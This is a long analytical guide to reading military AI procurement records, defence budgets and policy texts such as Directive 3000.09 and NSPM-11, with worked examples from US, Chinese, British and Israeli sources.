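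Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon has since deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including $142 million for Pavement. A defence official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules to justify the deletion. Anyone studying the Pavement contract must now rely on copies that other people saved.

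### What Chinese tenders reveal

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its tenders (invitations to bid) online. Foreign researchers read them closely because the PLA reveals little else about its AI.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Harnessed Lightning* in October 2021. The report drew on more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The researchers picked out 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010. They calculated that about 1.9% of the public contracts awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy, and that China's People's Liberation Army probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

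These figures are easy to misread. The 343 contracts are 0.5% of the 66,000 records, but 1.9% of the awarded contracts, which the South China Morning Post put at just over 18,300. Most of the records were presumably something other than awards. The same article reversed CSET's finding that only 8% of the 273 suppliers, or about 22, were named in US export controls and sanctions. It reported that only 22 were free of US Commerce Department restrictions.

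Classifying the contracts also took judgement. When a second coder sorted the 343 contracts into the study's seven categories of use, the two coders initially disagreed on half of them, according to a newsletter reproduced in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021). The total number of AI contracts is therefore safer to quote than the number in any one category.

In CSET's next large study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 to examine who wins the contracts. They looked up the winners' websites and business registrations and credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership, but 11 of the 15 most successful were state-owned companies or research institutions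 tied to the defence sector.

The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $270 million a year. That is a sixth of the estimate in *Harnessed Lightning*, but the later figure includes only published prices, while the earlier one is an estimate for the whole PLA, so the gap doesn't mean that spending fell. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, though their counts give 20%.

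In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined the requests that come before a contract award. They found more than 9,000 from the same two years, including requests for software to support targeting and for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the work was experimental. They found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell whether any of the proposals led to a working product.

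A tender that names a specific model is easier to interpret. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. They also examined one of the biggest contract winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, whose product page advertises Chinese-made components and whose computing equipment runs mainly on Huawei chips.

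A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned its rival Qwen. Reuters had received the Jamestown study early but could not verify all of its tenders. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) added more examples, including a laboratory's request for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter export controls and chose examples that supported their case. All three groups read PLA procurement documents, so some of their examples may overlap. Together, the examples make it nearly certain that PLA units wanted DeepSeek, but they don't show how many units use it.

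Cheung and Lau write in their Jamestown study that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would post more than the 66,000 records in *Harnessed Lightning* within three days. The platform may have grown enormously, or the two studies may be counting different things. Until the figure is checked, researchers should not use it to calculate what share of PLA purchases involves DeepSeek.

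The tenders contain little about reliability. Cheung and Lau found more in Chinese research papers, where military specialists reported that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes gave risky tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

Researchers also check tenders against export controls. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, listed Chinese universities and institutes that had sought restricted American hardware and marked the entries that had led to a contract. Costello (2026), in a report for the data company WireScreen, traced 374 organisations through more than 3,800 procurement records, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. But a restricted chip in a tender doesn't prove anyone broke the export rules. Reuters could not determine whether PLA-linked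 institutions had bought their Nvidia chips before the restrictions began, and Nvidia pointed to the trade in second-hand products.

### Missing purchases and vanishing records

All these studies of Chinese procurement depend on what the PLA chooses to post, which excludes classified purchases. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA posts detailed requests partly to attract commercial companies from outside the traditional defence industry. That would make private suppliers look more important than they are. Suppose the PLA buys 100 AI systems from state-owned companies and 100 from private ones, but publishes only 20 of the state-owned purchases and 60 of the private ones. Private companies would then account for 75% of published purchases but only half of all purchases.

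The lack of major weapons systems among the 9,000 requests is weak evidence about whether China is developing them with AI, since an army would probably keep such purchases off a public website. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the PLA published fewer notices next year, it might be buying less AI or hiding more of it.

Access to the Chinese records is also shrinking. CSET published the raw contract data for *Harnessed Lightning* on a public website. By 2026, the requests that Probasco and colleagues had studied were no longer available online. Partly for that reason, and partly because the material was sensitive, the team did not cite individual documents. Readers with questions about a source have to write to the authors. The findings may be accurate, but outsiders can no longer check quotations against the original documents.

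### Contract terms that bear on safety

A researcher who obtains the contract or its statement of work can look for four kinds of term.

| Term | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test requirements | Who runs the tests, how often and on what data | A supplier that tests its own product on familiar data can get flattering results |
| Acceptance criteria | The error rate the software must achieve, and under what conditions | They set the standard for the army to accept the product |
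| Data rights | Who may keep, share and reuse the data, outputs and logs | Without these rights the army may be unable to hand material to an independent tester |
| Update terms | Notice of changes to the model, and new tests after each change | Old test results may not apply to the new version |

Acceptance criteria need careful reading. Suppose a contract requires that, in daylight images of open country, at least 90 of every 100 vehicles the software marks as tanks really are tanks. The clause sets a minimum precision but doesn't show that the software reached it. Software could also pass by marking only the most obvious tanks and missing the rest. A researcher would want to see a second requirement for the share of real tanks found, and some mention of night, snow and towns.

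Under White House budget office guidance, as GAO summarises it, suppliers should have no access to the data used to test their systems, and that data should resemble what the system will meet in use as closely as possible. This is a useful standard, but the guidance exempts national security systems, so a weapons contract that falls short does not necessarily break a rule. Researchers can still reasonably ask why the Pentagon would accept a weaker test for targeting software than a civilian agency should apply to a benefits system.

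Maven's early contracts lacked such terms. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs the imagery programme, told GAO that the Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. As a result, the officials could not hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries. They said they were now adding measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They also described giving several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. The officials said they had held a two-day meeting on data rights, after which staff wanted more training.

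This is fairly strong evidence about how the Pentagon bought the software, because officials rarely gain by admitting that they couldn't hold a supplier to account. GAO also examined 44 contracts and agreements across its 13 cases. The early contracts were weak, but the quality of a contract doesn't prove whether today's Maven is reliable. GAO's account concerns the programme that detects objects in imagery, so it doesn't apply directly to the Maven Smart System.

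The same audit describes a civilian example of problems caused by missing contract terms. FEMA, the US disaster agency, bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the supplier to test it after the award. For another tool, which assessed damage from aerial images, FEMA had not secured the rights to share the results with other agencies. Its staff noticed that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not record this, and FEMA kept the supplier for another year. A researcher searching contracts would have found the renewal and might have taken it as a sign that FEMA was satisfied.

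Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments should write testable requirements before inviting bids, and should use the contract to specify what a supplier must prove and who is responsible for which failures. They also want states to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and test procedures, so that outsiders can compare contracts against them. Even with interviews and a closed workshop, the two researchers found it difficult to establish how states apply their promises about responsible AI when they buy AI systems.

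The army may have required tests even if a document contains no test clause, because the requirements are often in a separate plan or a classified annex. The best next step is to ask the buying office a narrow question, such as whether the supplier must retest after each model update.

### Common misreadings

A tender is evidence that an army wants something, but not that it received it. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, and Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them. Dividing the 2,857 awards in CSET's 2025 study by the 9,000 requests in the 2026 one is not a reliable way to estimate how many requests succeeded, because one purchase can generate several notices and some awards went to a single chosen supplier without competition.

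A contract award does not prove that the product entered service. The US Department of Veterans Affairs paid for software that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk, then retired it in January 2023 before it went into production.

Contract ceilings attract headlines but can far exceed the money committed. The four AI companies' 2025 agreements had ceilings of $200 million each, which a careless reader could report as $800 million of spending. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement, about 1% of the ceiling. A supplier's asking price is even weaker evidence of spending. Army officials told GAO about proposed licence fees for the XM-30's AI of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, more than $500 million a year in total, but the Army rejected the proposal.

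The label "AI" can also mislead. McFaul and colleagues counted purchases that "may involve" AI, including hardware that could support it, and their keywords for project titles included "server", "data" and "analysis". A language model also checked each notice, and a person decided when the model and the keyword search disagreed. That probably removed many errors, but a powerful server can meet the definition even if its owner doesn't use it for AI.

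Sellers and developers have reasons to exaggerate. Researchers at a Chinese university announced that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. When reading a contract, it helps outside researchers to replace the word "AI" with the task the software must perform, such as finding ships in radar images. If the documents don't specify a task, the researchers have evidence of a purchase but very little idea of what the army bought.

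## Reading defence budgets

A budget can show that a programme exists before anyone signs a contract for it. The figures are easy to misread because a new budget mostly lists what the armed forces want to spend, and Congress may give them less.

### How the American budget is put together

Each year the president asks Congress for money for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. Congress normally responds by passing an authorisation act, which approves programmes, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. In 2025 it also provided extra money for defence through a reconciliation law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Budget documents list this extra money as "mandatory" and the ordinary yearly money as "discretionary". The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's second official name), puts the total 2027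 request at $1.45 trillion, of which $350 billion is mandatory. Most of the new money for AI and drones is in the mandatory part, so it depends on Congress passing another reconciliation law.

Researchers can start with the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists research programmes one per line. A companion table, the P-1, covers purchases. Each research line has a number, called a programme element, and usually a justification sheet that divides the programme into projects. Most civilian salaries and running costs are in operation and maintenance accounts, where small sums are harder to follow. The explanatory statement for the 2026 act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, treats each of those accounts as a single item but covers research and purchases line by line.

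Researchers can use form DD 1414 to check what Congress did with a budget request. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions*, for example, tracks each line from the printed request to the approved sum. The R-1's column for the current year is less dependable. In the 2025 edition, the Department of Defense used placeholders for some 2024 figures because Congress had not yet passed a full-year budget. The 2026 column in the latest edition is more dependable. Its figure of $35.01 billion for defence-wide research matches the one in OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, a record of White House approvals to spend.

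### A Joint Staff dashboard, line by line

The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US military officer, is building a dashboard with AI applications to help that officer advise the president. The programme's justification sheet is in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), under programme element 0305248J. The sheet's title refers to the Joint Staff's "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer". The R-1 table lists the same number under "Chief Data Officer", so searching it for "artificial intelligence" would miss the programme.

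| Part of the sheet | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $14.4 million | $67.0 million requested |
| First line of work | Automate the orders book for assigning forces | Continue, and add tools for logistics, readiness and exercises |
| Second | Combine maps and intelligence for the crisis team | Continue |
| Third | Improve access to data on weapons requirements | Continue under a renamed process |
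| Fourth | Digitise the strategic planning system | Set up a "War Data Platform" for trying out AI tools quickly |
| Scheduled test events | None | None |

The 2027 request is 4.7 times the 2026 sum. Planned spending then rises from $79.3 million in 2028 to $85.5 million in 2031, so the Joint Staff evidently expects a lasting programme. The Pentagon attributes the increase to expanding the existing work and setting up the new platform, but it doesn't say how much of the extra $52.6 million goes to each, so the platform might cost $5 million or $45 million. The 2026 budget contained no projections for 2027, so a reader also can't tell whether the Joint Staff had planned the increase for years.

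The sheet also gives no date for the platform's first use, though work on it should begin in fiscal 2027. The strategic planning system is no longer listed, although the Pentagon promises to "sustain" its earlier efforts. The Joint Staff may have finished that work, abandoned it or moved it elsewhere. The platform is also meant to deliver AI tools by "bypassing traditional funding cycles", which matters more to outside researchers because, if it succeeds, later tools may never get their own budget lines.

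The Pentagon writes of "developing and testing" the applications, but the sheet gives no test date, required error rate or named tester. Other entries in the same volume do include such details. The one for a $62.7 million project to modernise training simulations lists a laboratory assessment by the National Security Agency and the 2027 exercise in which staff will first use several new features. The gaps in the dashboard's sheet are weak evidence that nobody has scheduled a major test. They reveal little about routine testing, since software teams often check each small release without listing it as an event.

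Official sheets also contain mistakes. According to a note in the same volume, the 2026 amounts for two training projects were swapped. In the printed figures, one project's budget falls by 73% in 2027 and the other's grows to 2.6 times its size. In the corrected figures, the first falls by 34% and the second rises by 9%.

### Why totals for AI spending disagree

A reporter could put the Pentagon's AI request for 2027 at $58.5 billion or at $102.5 billion, and cite a source for either. The trade site MeriTalk gives the lower figure, for AI and joint command and control. The Department of War gives the higher one in its mandatory overview, for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Both include $46 billion for computing infrastructure, and simple arithmetic connects them:

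- The higher total is $102.5 billion.
- Taking out $53.6 billion for drones and defences against drones leaves $48.9 billion.
- Adding $9.6 billion of other spending on AI and command systems gives $58.5 billion.

The $9.6 billion is inferred on the assumption that MeriTalk's total includes all the mandatory AI money. It is presumably discretionary spending on systems such as the Maven Smart System, which MeriTalk mentions. Neither the $46 billion nor the $53.6 billion is a good measure of one year's spending, because both are for efforts that will last several years.

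Totals for drones vary too. The R-1 requests $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the $53.6 billion plus $1 billion of discretionary money. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) uses a wider total that covers drones and counter-drone technology across the Pentagon. Adding MeriTalk's figure of $20.6 billion for counter-drone spending to the $54.6 billion gives $75.2 billion, but this counts $14.4 billion twice because that part of the counter-drone money is already in the group's budget. Officials may have reached $75 billion some other way, and a reporter could ask them how.

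The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and Breaking Defense (2026) calculates the increase at 24,070%. Part of that increase is money moved from other budget lines. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep. The R-1 had about $1 billion for unmanned systems on a different line in 2026, and that line falls to $37 million in 2027.

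The heading is also misleading. The R-1 lists the group's whole budget under prototypes, but the mandatory overview assigns $16.9 billion to buying unmanned systems and $13.5 billion to logistics. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and integration that let autonomous systems work together. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that research money can pay for finished items, though typically not for a large lot of one item. So the fact that a drone is in the research budget is poor evidence that it is still experimental.

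Defence budgets often fund AI under names that don't mention it. The overview requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", but the details are classified. The R-1 has no line with that name, but it lists exactly $2.4 billion of mandatory money for "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", which is probably the same item. Another line, "Alpha-1", would get $1.47 billion. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a data vendor's summary of the previous year's sheet, describes work on access to data and AI tools. Three Army lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in their names go from $68 million in 2026 to nothing in 2027. The Army may have cut the research or moved it into other programmes.

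None of the $46 billion for infrastructure appears to be in the research table. Defence Blog, a military news site, found $4.2 billion of mandatory money for infrastructure in the P-1. If the overview is right, the rest must be in other purchasing or operating accounts. Budgets for smaller programmes can also omit computing costs. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), summarising GAO's audit, notes that agencies may underestimate the cost of AI by leaving out cloud services and computing power.

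Outsiders can't correct these totals for secret work, because the R-1 doesn't show how much classified spending is for AI. Classified programmes make up $58.7 billion (17%) of the $343.7 billion research request, up from $37.2 billion in 2026.

Comparisons between years can mislead if they leave out money from supplementary laws. The Air Force is developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a semi-autonomous drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. Military Times (2026) reports that its research budget would rise from $827 million in fiscal 2026 to about $1.37 billion in 2027, an increase of 66%. Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase* shows that only $151 million of the 2026 money came from the ordinary budget, while $677 million came from a reconciliation law. A comparison that left out the reconciliation money would show a ninefold increase.

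The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, reports that a supplementary budget request for the Iran war could also repeat requests for weapons already in the 2027 budget. An earlier version of the report noted that Congress had passed neither of the two regular defence laws for 2027. At that time, the House Appropriations Committee was proposing $3.2 billion less in discretionary money for selected weapons than the Pentagon had requested. All the 2027 figures here are requests, so it would be inaccurate to describe them as what the Pentagon will spend.

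### Test money as a sign of safety

Unreliable weapons are more likely to reach soldiers if an armed force spends heavily on buying them and little on checking them. The R-1 appears to show this imbalance, though other budget lines complicate the comparison. Money for drones rises sharply, while the request for the Pentagon's independent operational testers, who judge whether equipment works in realistic conditions, falls by two-thirds.

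| Research line | 2026, $ million | 2027 request, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation (whole account) | 336 | 112 |
| Live Fire Testing (a new, separate line) | 0 | 9 |
| Test & Evaluation Science & Technology | 1,674 | 3,834 |
| Central Test and Evaluation Investment | 808 | 1,154 |

Together, the four lines rise by about 80%. A critic could therefore use the same table to argue that test funding has collapsed, and a Pentagon spokesperson to argue that it has boomed. The two large lines pay mainly for test technology and facilities, which help only if competent, independent people run the tests and report any bad results.

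About $97 million of the $224 million cut to the independent account comes from live-fire testing, which measures how much damage weapons do and how well vehicles and crews survive hits. Such tests reveal little about whether software can tell a truck from a missile launcher. The remaining $127 million comes from operational testing and analysis, which are much more relevant to AI reliability.

Testing may also continue inside the programmes. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy includes test activities, and an official told Breaking Defense that people were already working with companies to test autonomy software and give feedback. This is real testing, but the organisation that wants the drones is paying for it. Comparing spending on testing with spending on purchases can also mislead, because 10,000 drones running the same software don't need 10,000 separate evaluations.

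The request strongly suggests that the Pentagon wants a smaller independent test account, but it reveals little about how thoroughly anyone has tested a particular AI system. Congress may not agree to the cut. For 2026, the Department of Defense requested $416 million for the same account, including $98 million from reconciliation, and the latest R-1 lists the 2026 total as $336 million. A researcher assessing one system should ask which budget line pays for its operational test and whether the tester reports to the programme's manager.

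Researchers can also compare the timing of purchases with the timing of tests. The Air Force asked in April 2026 for $996.5 million to start producing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and Air Force Materiel Command (2026) announced a live-fire test in July. Asking for production money before testing ends is common, because budgets take so long to pass. It would be more worrying if the Air Force ordered large numbers before it had the results. Researchers can't tell from the budget documents whether it will, because the documents don't include the number of aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

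Spending on civilian-harm staff is even harder to trace. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, reported cuts to this work, but the R-1 is the wrong place to confirm them because staff pay would normally come from the large operating accounts. A small office can close without noticeably changing the total in those accounts. Staff numbers, job titles and the office's publications are likely to be better evidence.

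### China's single figure

China announces one total for defence each March. Its 2019 defence white paper divided past spending into personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment, without separate figures for AI or testing. Researchers therefore have to build estimates from contract notices. CSET, for example, used partial records for 2020 to estimate AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. That estimate is not comparable with the Pentagon's $58.5 billion, which is a request that includes years of computing infrastructure.

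The difference in openness can also make the more open country look worse. American researchers can see a proposed two-thirds cut to an independent test account and ask officials to defend it. If China made the same cut, its published budget would not show it.

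## Comparing written rules with practice

Armed forces publish some of the rules for their AI even when they keep the systems secret. A published rule gives outside researchers a standard to check practice against, and often names the official who must meet it. Researchers first need to know exactly what the rule requires, which is often less than press reports suggest. They can then look for signs that the official has complied.

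### How to read a policy text

Six features of a text determine how much it promises:

1. **Legal force.** An act of Congress binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, and a strategy may only set goals.
2. **Whom it binds.** A defence ministry's rule may not apply to intelligence agencies, allies or suppliers.
3. **Definitions.** The glossary may give an ordinary word a narrow meaning.
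4. **Exceptions.** Some systems may fall outside the rule altogether.
5. **Waivers.** Find out who may suspend the rule, on what grounds, and whether they must tell anyone.
6. **Records.** Check whether anyone has to write anything down. "Must" and "will" usually create a duty, while "should" often doesn't.

A summary of a rule is a poor substitute for its text. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is vaguer. It covers companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The think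 tank's summary is a sensible interpretation of this wording, because one of those policies is that no supplier should be able to block the use of a system that troops depend on.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that the same memo requires the military to deploy new models within a month. The memo's public text demands access only "without delay". The 30-day deadline comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026.

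### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists later versions from May 2017 and January 2023. The think tank CNAS called the 2023 version the first major update when introducing a commentary in *NOTEWORTHY* by Scharre (2023). Scharre had led the group that drafted the original directive.

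The Department of Defense's current policy on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

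The primer also explains that human judgment requires a person to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who releases an autonomous drone over a chosen valley for one hour could satisfy the rule without approving individual targets. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot goes further than the written policy.

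It is very hard for an outsider to prove that an army has broken such a flexible rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Investigators could use a log to check whether an army followed that rule. But five seconds is hardly enough time to compare a target with the original video, so an army could obey the rule and still lack human control.

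The glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile fired at six tanks that an operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that will attack any tank of a certain model it finds is autonomous, even if a person chose the model.

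Small changes in wording can mislead readers. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to "a human operator", while the 2023 version has "an operator". The new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the omission of "human" does not mean that software can fill that role.

The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably applies to the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. If the directive doesn't cover Maven, nobody can cite it as evidence that humans controlled the targeting in Iran.

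NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews. In late July, the law and policy site Just Security described the update as pending. There has been no clear public sign since then that the Pentagon has issued it, so the January 2023 version remains the safest to quote.

### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding.

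Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended. They also check the operators' training and screens, and confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

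Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review, though not from ordinary testing and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects, not people, as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
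- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers.

The second exemption presumably covers the Phalanx gun and the Patriot and Aegis systems in their defensive roles. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists all three among weapons that have long been able to select and attack targets without a person firing each shot.

The first exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. An engineer could examine such a weapon and show what it can do, but would need the manual or the orders to know whether it should have gone through senior review.

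Formal development starts fairly late, after early research and a preliminary design review, so a laboratory can build an experimental weapon without senior approval. But the definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use, so these still need the second review. This matters for the drones that the Pentagon lists under prototypes in its 2027 budget request.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

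The public knows almost nothing about how often the reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have been reviewed. A Pentagon official who was asked about this at a January 2023 briefing declined to comment on individual weapons. Every weapon up to 2019 may have been exempt, the reviews may have been secret, or officials may have skipped them. The lack of known cases does little to show which explanation is right.

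### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has added three reporting duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. The secretary must also send them a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons each year through 2029. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

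These duties are statutory, so the Pentagon can't drop them by rewriting the directive. The notices may never become public, but researchers can ask committee members specific questions about them, such as whether they received this year's report. Members can often answer that without disclosing the report's contents. If the Pentagon updated the directive in September, the committees should have been notified by early October.

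In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository for failures and near misses. Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit but doesn't expressly require a record of each target a weapon selects, so the draft would create evidence that may not exist today. The bill was not yet law in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include guardrails in the final version.

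### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy favors speed over the slow reviews in the directive. Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by an act of Congress. The strategy also required the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release, but left guidance on how to do this for later.

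Directive 3000.09 is not an act of Congress. An important question for the Pentagon is whether the board could therefore waive the directive's testing rules, or whether only the deputy secretary could. A board waiver might not trigger the notice to Congress, because the law concerns waivers issued under the directive itself.

Researchers can check a strategy against its own deadlines. The Pentagon had promised first demonstrations of its priority AI projects by July. Kane and Chaudhry write that it missed the deadline and has made no statement on the projects' status. This is good evidence that the strategy's targets don't describe what the department does. The 30-day rule alone therefore can't show that any model reached soldiers within 30 days. To check that, researchers would need the model's release date and the date a unit first had access to it.

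### British, Chinese and Israeli texts

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024. The rulebook covers AI throughout defence, so unlike Directive 3000.09 it clearly includes decision-support software. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and project teams to assess ethical risks. A researcher can use Britain's freedom of information law to ask how many of these officers are in post and how many assessments they have seen. JSP 936 is internal policy, and British policy also relies on a flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". The rulebook is strong evidence that the ministry has assigned these duties, but much weaker evidence that staff have time to perform them.

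China's best-known public texts on military AI are diplomatic papers. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, including a complete absence of human intervention, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, and an ability to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, one with a working stop button falls outside the definition, so China could support a ban while building many weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous. In a 2021 position paper, China urged states to keep weapons under human control. Both texts show what Beijing wants other governments to hear, but they don't reveal what orders a Chinese drone unit has received.

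Chinese experts have also endorsed more detailed standards. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed on after nearly two years of talks. They include testing in conditions close to real use and publishing parts of the test process. The talks were between academics and former officials, so the list isn't Chinese policy, but it is still useful for checking what any country's rules require.

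After press reports about its use of AI to identify people as targets, the Israeli military said in a June 2024 statement that the software was an aid to intelligence analysts and that military directives require them to examine each target independently. The public can't read those directives, so outsiders can't check for exceptions or waivers, or find out what an "independent" examination involves. The military was also answering serious accusations and had a strong incentive to describe its procedures favourably. The statement is fair evidence that the duty exists on paper, but researchers need testimony and records of individual strikes to assess whether analysts performed it.

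### From a duty to its trace

Researchers can compare a rule with practice one duty at a time:

1. Copy the exact sentence that creates the duty, with the document's date.
2. Identify who must perform it. If the text names no one, record that as a weakness.
3. Find out whether that office has the staff and money. Job advertisements, budgets and audits can help. For instance, Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports a GAO finding that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed.
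4. Work out what trace the duty would leave if someone performed it, and who would hold that trace.
5. Request the trace, and ask the responsible office a narrow question about it.
6. Compare the result with what would be likely if the office had ignored the duty.

The table applies step 4 to Directive 3000.09 and the related laws.

| Duty | Who performs it | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an autonomous weapon before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | An entry in the yearly report to Congress |
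| Record why a weapon is exempt from review | The programme's staff, under acquisition guidance | One document before development and another before fielding |
| Test the weapon again after changes | The service that owns it | A new test plan or a contract for testing |
| Train operators in the weapon's limits | The service that owns it | Course outlines, training certificates |
| Report a waiver | The Pentagon | A notice to Congress |

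The second duty, which is easy to overlook, may be the most useful. The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that official guidance calls for a written record of each decision to treat a weapon as exempt. If staff follow that guidance, a record exists even for weapons that never went through senior review.

Suppose a researcher requests the exemption record for a particular drone, and the Pentagon replies that it searched and found none. The researcher estimates a 10% chance of this reply if the record exists, because the search could miss it, and a 95% chance if staff never wrote one. The reply is therefore 9.5 times as likely if staff never wrote the record. If the researcher began with even odds, the probability that staff never wrote it rises to about 90%. If the Pentagon instead refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists, the odds barely change, because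 it could give that answer in either case.

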